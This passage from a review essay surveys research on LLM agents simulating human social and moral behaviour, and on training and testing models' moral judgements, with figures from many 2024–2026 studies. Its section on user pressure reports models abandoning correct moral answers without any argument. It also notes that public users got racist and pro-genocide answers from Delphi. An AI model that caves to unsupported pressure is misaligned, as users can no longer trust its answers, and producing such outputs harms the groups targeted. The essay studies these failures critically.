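| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 per cent |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5 per cent |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) quotes the well-known finding from the first version of the study that the agents replicated people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did themselves. On the current figures, always giving the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same measure (59.3/79.5). It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency a simulation closes. The best one closes 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points, or about two-thirds.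 That is still a good result, and simulations given only demographic details closed almost none of the gap.

The interviews did not help predict behaviour in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given the interview and survey answers was off by 0.29 on average when predicting people's choices. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when repeated. The simulated players also favoured the most profitable choices too strongly. This is a problem for simulated societies, whose results mostly depend on who shares, robs or punishes.

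One of the five experiments tested how a person's perceived intentions affect blame. Across all five, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at 0.92, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times the human one. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the simulated effect would recruit about 1/24 of the participants needed. In one experiment, people showed no significant effect, but agents built from demographic details and agents built from survey answers showed significant effects in opposite directions.

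The agents' attitudes were also too easy to predict from their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 in people, 0.38 in the best simulation and 0.57 in the one based on demographic details. A value learner trained on these agents would overestimate how much conservatives agree with one another.

### Matching the group

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each, a defector got 10 from a cooperating neighbour, and every other payoff was zero. The researchers called the two moves GREEN and BROWN to make the agents less likely to recognise the game.

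The researchers tried nine language models on a grid of 625 players and kept Llama 4, because its overall level of cooperation was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. It also reached similar levels on the grid and in an uneven network, where some players had many more neighbours than others. The grid result is partly due to choosing the model that fit best, but the researchers did not use the uneven network to make that choice.

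The individual players matched less well. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation between players in how often they cooperated.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37 per cent | 17 points | 29 per cent | 7 points |
| Uneven network | 41 per cent | 16 points | 31 per cent | 15 points |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29 per cent | 21 points | 24 per cent | 5 points |
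| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled | 32 per cent | 21 points | 36 per cent | 9 points |

Agents also responded to their neighbours differently from how people did. On the fixed grid, after an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a person's by about 39 percentage points on average. After an agent had defected, its neighbours' cooperation had the opposite effect to the one it had on people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones but did not correct these responses.

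These differences matter when a researcher changes the rules. For example, cooperation is 50 per cent both in a group where half the members always cooperate and half never do, and in a group where everyone tosses a coin each round. If players can expel those who defect most, the first group will soon consist entirely of cooperators, while the second will hardly change. A simulation that matches average cooperation but not individual behaviour could therefore be badly wrong about partner choice, which is the sort of mechanism researchers use simulations to study.

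### Rebuilding published experiments

A single game can't show which human findings a model reproduces, so *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that turns published experiments into tasks for LLM agents. A language model extracts the instructions, conditions and statistical tests from a paper, and human reviewers check them. The agents then answer as if they were participants, and the platform applies the original analysis to their answers. The first 12 studies include Knobe's story about the company chairman, the dictator game and a trust game.

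The follow-up, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), tests 45 hypotheses from these studies. Each hypothesis has some support from later research on people. The paper covers ten models and four ways of setting up an agent, from no description to a detailed life story, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and setup.

The main score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. Let h₊, h₋ and h₀ be the probabilities, given the human data, that an effect is positive, negative or absent, and let a₊, a₋ and a₀ be the same for the agents. Then

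agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀.

Suppose the human data make a positive effect 98 per cent likely and no effect 2 per cent likely, while the agents' data make them 30 and 70 per cent likely. Agreement is then 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70, or about 0.31.

The best combination averaged 0.59. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. In one study, people preferred a certain outcome when the wording emphasised gains and a gamble when it emphasised losses. The agents often chose the certain outcome under both wordings, so their choices were more consistent than people's.

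Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Adding a life story to an agent's demographic details improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 11. There is no obvious way to predict whether either change will improve or worsen agreement on a new moral hypothesis.

Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, and today's best models may well do better. But Liu and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably agree with people more than smaller ones did, and the inflated effects in the interview study came from Claude Opus 5.5.

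Complicated hypotheses seem harder to reproduce. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. Many interesting claims about morality predict interactions, including the claim that hiding people's records will help unconditional givers more than matchers.

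### When the model has read the experiment

A simulation can also match people because the model's training data included the experiment. This is called contamination. For example, if the training data included the finding that most people would pull the lever in the trolley problem, the simulated agents may repeat that answer, and the match would not be evidence about how people decide.

*How are those AI participants doing anyway*, an online review, describes a study in which GPT's moral judgements correlated at 0.95 with the average human judgement. To check for contamination, the researchers gave the model the beginning of each scenario and compared its continuation with the real one. The continuations differed, so the researchers concluded that the data had not leaked. This check can detect memorised text, but a model that cannot reproduce a scenario's wording may still have learned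 from its training data how people judged the scenario.

Liu and colleagues have better reasons to think that memory does not explain their results. Models could usually identify the classic studies but still failed to reproduce many of them. They did worse on the famous strategic games than on social psychology, and disguising the studies changed agreement by at most 5.2 percentage points. The failures are convincing because a model that had memorised a result could have repeated it. The evidence that the successes were real predictions is weaker.

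The best protection is to use experiments whose results were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's responses under each condition, and the researchers compared the simulated differences between conditions with those in the human data. The predictions correlated strongly with the human results and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. Accuracy remained high for studies unpublished at the training cutoff. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished studies.

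The best evidence so far that a model can predict new human results comes from more than one kind of experiment. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4's forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

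Testing a model on unpublished experiments still has limits. A new experiment may test a familiar effect, which a model can predict from older studies. Lehr (2024) reported that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. Later models may also be trained on the new experiment's results. And in most survey experiments people answer alone, so predicting their answers is weak evidence that a model can simulate a society whose agents bargain, gossip and retaliate. The experiment on leaders' contributions by Wang and colleagues came closer to avoiding these problems, because people played in groups and the researchers collected the human data after running the simulation.

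### What simulations are good for

Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that LLM social simulations are a promising research method. The case for them is strongest when they help researchers decide what to test on people. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined their use for pilot studies, choosing among interventions and finding published effects that need replication. A useful ranking of ten interventions can save money even if every predicted effect is too large. Bickley, an economist who commented on the study, notes that GPT-4 overestimated effects about twofold and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone.

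Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct a simulation. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing participants with simulated ones unreliable, and mainly studies a way to use model predictions without substituting them for people's responses. In a simple version of this approach, agents might judge 10,000 moral vignettes and approve of the action in 80 per cent. Researchers then ask people about a random 200 of the vignettes, and find that the agents approve in 78 per cent of them and people in 70 per cent. Subtracting the 8-point difference from 80 gives an estimate of 72 per cent for people's approval across the full set. Because the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the agents imitate people poorly, though it is then less precise.

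### Would the result survive a new layout?

A simulation may match people with one prompt and fail with another that means the same thing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told both agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and changed only the layout of the description. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bullet list than when it was ordinary prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

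A researcher might conclude that self-interested people betray one another if the descriptions were written in bullet points, but that they learn to cooperate if the descriptions were in prose. The moral types in *Why Are We Moral?* also come from written descriptions, so they need the same check. Other choices mattered less. Moral language in the rules increased cooperation, but changing how agents saw the game's history had little effect.

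Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit their simulations by varying such choices before they draw conclusions. A simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis needs a modest audit. One used to explain why something happens needs a more thorough audit, and one used to guide policy needs the most thorough.

They also distinguish changes that should affect the results from changes that shouldn't. In their simulated social network, starting with slightly more links between people who agreed raised the share of interactions within the same side from 46 to 54 per cent. Real networks also differ in how many of these links they have, so the result limits which networks a claim about echo chambers applies to. But putting a simulated person's description in a bullet list doesn't correspond to any difference between real people, so a result that depends on the layout comes from the software.

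Passing an audit doesn't show that simulated agents behave like people. DeepSeek's agents behaved almost identically in both layouts, but they could still have behaved unlike people in both.

### How many observations is a society worth?

Simulations can quickly produce thousands of agents, which makes it easy to overstate how much evidence there is. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a model private briefings about a budget. In some runs, the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. All of them took a short personality test before and after. The copies that talked changed their answers by about 0.92 points more, summed over five traits, than those that received the same briefings but did not talk. The difference was nearly the same for two unrelated budgets.

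Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing only to themselves also changed, by about 0.7 points more than copies that neither wrote to themselves nor talked to others. The extra change from talking to others was not statistically significant, so much of the drift may come from producing a long text. Agents that talk to one another still share a history, so their answers may be correlated.

If *k* societies each have *m* agents, and *ρ* is the correlation between agents in the same society, the number of independent observations is

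km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 20 societies of 50 agents and a correlation of 0.2 between agents in the same society, the effective sample size is 1,000/10.8, or about 93. If half of the agents cooperate, treating all 1,000 as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, when it should be 5.2.

| Societies | Agents in each | Total agents | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
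| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 |

Running ten times as many societies adds a great deal of information, whereas making each society ten times larger adds almost none. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Zheng and colleagues measured values between −0.08 and 0.13, and at 0.13 the first row would count as about 136 observations. Researchers should estimate the correlation from their own runs or, more safely, count each society once, as Zheng and colleagues advise. They have to count each society once when the outcome describes the whole society, such as whether a moral type survived.

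These are all observations of a language model. More runs give a more precise estimate of its behavior, but they don't reduce the difference between the model and people.

### Accepting or rejecting a simulated finding

Someone who wants to use a simulated finding about morality can check it in this order, starting with the cheapest steps.

1. State whether the claim is about what people say, what they do, how groups turn out, or why. Matching survey answers doesn't support a claim about sharing food.
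2. Read the prompts and the rules. If they told the agents to behave in the way the study reports, reject the claim that the behaviour emerged.
3. Count societies instead of agents and recalculate the uncertainty. If the effect is no longer clear, run more societies before going further.
4. Change the layout, wording and order of the prompts, and try several model families. If the direction of the effect reverses, treat the finding as a product of the software.
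5. Compare the simulation with existing human data on the average, the spread between individuals and the way individuals respond to one another. If only the average matches, reject any explanation of why people behave as they do.
6. Find out whether the model could have read the human results. If it could, don't count a match as a prediction, but do count a failure.
7. Register a prediction about people, along with the result that would refute it. Plan the human study for an effect much smaller than the simulated one.
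8. Run the study. If people show the effect, accept the finding for the kinds of people and conditions tested. If they don't, and the study was large enough to detect an effect that would matter, reject it, however stable it was in the simulation.

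## Training AI systems on human moral judgements and testing the result

Once designers have chosen whose moral judgements to follow, the most direct way to teach them to a language model is fine-tuning, which means further training the model on descriptions of cases paired with people's verdicts. The model can learn how verdicts depend on the details of a case. But designers usually give it only one verdict per case, so it doesn't learn how many people disagreed or why.

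Designers can also train a reward model. People pick the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, typically with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Keswani and colleagues used for kidney patients. The designers then train the main model to produce answers that score well. The scores keep some information about how strongly people lean one way, but each answer normally gets a single score based on everybody's choices, which hides disagreements like the one between Northtown and Southtown.

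Written principles are easier to inspect and argue about. Designers can use them in training, as in Constitutional AI, or put them in a prompt, as in the experiment that told models when to bargain. They are worse at recording how people trade one consideration off against another. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, rank principles for simple agents that learn by trial and error. In one of their 98 dilemmas, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever, which kills three, or pushes a bystander onto the track, which kills one. If "don't push anyone" ranks above "keep deaths low", the agent's score is

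(200P + 1 − d/5) / 201,

where *P* is 1 if the agent pushes nobody and 0 if it does, and *d* is the number of deaths. Pulling the lever scores 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. With the ranking reversed, pushing wins with 0.796. Someone who would push one man to save a thousand people, but not to save five, fits neither ranking.

### Delphi

Delphi is the fullest attempt to fine-tune a model on crowdsourced moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of it. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements on everyday topics, such as cutting contact with one's parents or Christmas music in November. Most came from educated white Americans. The total overstates how many judgements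 people made, because the researchers produced some entries by rewording or negating others. For example, they turned the judgement that protecting people's feelings is kind into a false statement that it is rude.

On cases held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 given no examples. It also handled added details well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In 259 situations written to test this, its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, though the size of the change matched only 74.5 per cent of the time.

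Some of Delphi's failures came from its contributors' judgements. For example, it rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on combinations of 38 human rights and 213 descriptions of people, and it denied the right in 1.3 per cent of cases. The rate was about 6 per cent for descriptions of people's wealth or class, such as "poor" or "homeless". When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent, so Delphi had apparently learned some facts about injustice as if they were moral judgements.

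The public quickly found other faults. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from it, and the website added a disclaimer within days.

Other critics objected to the whole idea because, in their view, Delphi turned the averaged opinions of one group of people into verdicts. Instead of "It's wrong," an answer like "most of our American crowdworkers disapproved" would let readers decide how much it should matter to them.

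Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes people's judgements and is not ready to serve as an authority. They compare it to Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements and look for the patterns behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct widely shared prejudices, and the researchers tried two such corrections. Training on corrected answers to questions from the public website cut the human-rights failures from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. A hybrid combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written rules, such as "do not kill". It was 3.7 per cent more accurate on questions meant to make Delphi err and 2.0 per cent less accurate on ordinary ones.

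This is a good defence of Delphi as a research tool, but the same paper reports using it to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator. In that role, its predictions of what crowdworkers would say determine what gets written. The human-rights test also depends on the researchers' own moral premise that everyone should have these rights.

### Moral judgements without human labels

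Delphi was 86.9 per cent accurate when trained on 0.1 per cent of its examples, fewer than 2,000 moral judgements. Training on the full set added only about six percentage points. The underlying language model had probably learned much of everyday morality from ordinary text.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to get moral judgements out of four open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B) without using human labels. Their method starts by labelling a few statements true or false at random. It then repeatedly proposes labels for new statements and revises old ones, mostly accepting changes that remove contradictions and make each label easier for the model to predict from the others.

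On 2,024 questions from the Norm Bank, the resulting labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for every model. Training the models on human labels gave about the same accuracy or lower. The labels were wrong on 4.1 per cent of the human-rights statements, compared with 9.9 per cent for the chat versions of the same models. The method helped least with judging which of two situations is more pleasant, where the smaller Llama model improved only from 52 to 60 per cent.

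The models still learned from text that people wrote, possibly including the Norm Bank, which had been public for years. A consistent prejudice could produce consistent labels. The method may save a designer the cost of labelling, but it provides no new evidence about people whose views were missing from the training text, so a hospital would still have to ask its patients.

### Performance and competence

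In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing AI systems' moral abilities. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news service that current systems do not have moral competence, though future ones might have it (UAB Reporter, 2026).

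In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), three language models scored higher than humans on criteria from three schools of moral philosophy. GPT-5 averaged 89 out of 100, Qwen 3.5 scored 84 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83, while humans averaged 74.

According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap gives several reasons not to infer competence from such scores. Models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so testers need new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong. Models' answers are also sensitive to small changes in presentation. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to repeat each case with different wording and formats.

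The roadmap also recommends that testers vary the facts of a case. A competent system's verdict should change when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. For example, lying to one's spouse becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. The last problem the roadmap raises is that cultures disagree about which considerations matter, which better questions cannot solve. It suggests an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

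Few existing tests meet these standards. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used prepared cases that point out the morally relevant facts, which makes the task much easier. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), six leading language models generally did better on standard cases than people without training in ethics. But several of the models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts when these were buried among irrelevant ones.

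A test also has to match the claim it is meant to support. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting how a population will judge a case from deriving a judgement validly from a moral theory. A system can do either without the other. A questionnaire may show that a model gives great weight to harm, but this doesn't identify the model's moral theory, because a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both care about harm and still disagree about pushing the man off the bridge.

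### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short cases and choose reasons from a list for 300 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

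The models and the annotators differed more in their reasons. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 38 per cent of the time. The three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. These models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did.

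However, people often disagree about reasons too. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap in the principles chosen was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model, where 1 means identical choices. The reasons a model lists may also have had little to do with its verdict, just as the men in the photograph experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made. Changing the facts is a better test because it shows which facts the verdict depends on.

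### How a 90 per cent score can hide the wrong rule

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 pairs of kidney patients. In each pair, one patient has a history of heavy drinking. In 875 pairs that patient still drinks, and most people choose the other patient. In the remaining 125, that patient has been sober for six years. Most people choose the sober patient in 100 of these pairs because the new kidney is no longer at special risk.

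The first system has learned to choose whoever has drunk less over their lifetime. It matches the majority in 875 + 25 = 900 cases, or 90 per cent. The second has learned to decide by the danger to the kidney, but makes random mistakes in 10 per cent of cases, so it also scores 90 per cent.

The hospital then takes 100 pairs in which the patient still drinks and changes one detail at a time.

| Version of the 100 cases | First system matches the majority | Second system matches the majority |
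|---|---|---|
| As written | 100 | 90 |
| The operation is on Tuesday instead of Monday | 100 | 90 |
| The drinker has been sober for six years | 20 | 90 |

The first system looks better until the relevant detail changes. A tester who checked only whether its answers stayed the same would have given it full marks. The rewritten cases also need new human judgements, because otherwise the tester is only guessing that people would change their minds. Even ten would usually be enough for the hospital to tell these two systems apart.

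### Changed details in real models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good cause, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly, or made the people at risk the decision-maker's own family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

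The 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas changed their answers too. Involving the family had the largest effect on them (12 points). Spelling out the benefits had the smallest effect on them (8 points), but the largest on most models.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether a model would react to vivid suffering as they did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small, old model, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the dilemmas, but its reactions correlated with theirs at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.20. With only 20 dilemmas, though, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so these figures aren't enough to rank the models reliably.

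### Pressure from the user

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven Llama, Mistral and Qwen models would change their answers when told, without being given a reason, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 32 per cent of their right answers when pushed away from it. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

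The evidence for this is weak, because the models got only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions right before any pressure, about what guessing would give. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, pushing it towards the official answer or away from it amounts in either case to contradicting its first answer. The two rates would then be equal even in a model with good moral judgement. The questions came from a dataset that Machidon and colleagues also used, where leading models did far better, so the researchers may have made a mistake in selecting or presenting them.

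GPT-4o mini dropped 68 per cent of its initially "right" moral answers without being given any argument against them, which is still worrying. GPT-4o dropped 13 per cent. In both directions, models gave in more when asked to reason step by step and less when told to ignore other people's opinions. A better test would use cases where nearly everyone agrees and the system starts with the right answer.

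### Exaggerated human biases

Training on human judgements can also pass on human biases, such as omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this bias with pairs of cases. In one version of a case, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if you say so, and in the other, the friend will do it unless you object. Someone who declines to intervene both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

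Lee and colleagues report that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, though the study used only 13 pairs of cases. Kim and Flanigan report that, in the same study, changing how yes-or-no questions were framed could flip the models' moral decisions. A system trained to imitate people may therefore exaggerate a tendency that its designers would already want to reduce.

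Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs, without a human comparison. Gemma 3 12B refused to intervene in both versions 55 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 45 per cent, Llama 3.1 70B 11 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6 per cent. In the three model families they compared by size, the larger model was less biased. Gemini's low figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model chose to intervene in both versions 23 per cent of the time.

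These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and such cases produced more of the bias. Some people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so not every double refusal is a mistake. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, while asking them to answer first and then argue against their answer increased it.

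### Averages that hide instability

The average of a model's answers to many versions of a question may describe a moral outlook that the model doesn't have. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether one kind of wrong, such as physical harm, was worse than another, such as disloyalty. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

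If a model ranks these wrongs, its choices should be transitive. For example, if it treats harm as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should treat harm as worse than disloyalty. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking. Only eight did when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least 90 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results stayed the same at only three of the six levels of severity.

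In the averages over all 12 sets, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as people do. For GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, this average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. A tester who saw only the averages would have concluded that these models had stable and rather human values.

Current systems may do better, because all five models answered without step-by-step reasoning and stronger models were available by the time the results came out in November 2026. A single ranking also isn't always the right goal. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should be able to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model's ranking should depend on whom it is serving, but it still shouldn't change when the order of two options is swapped.
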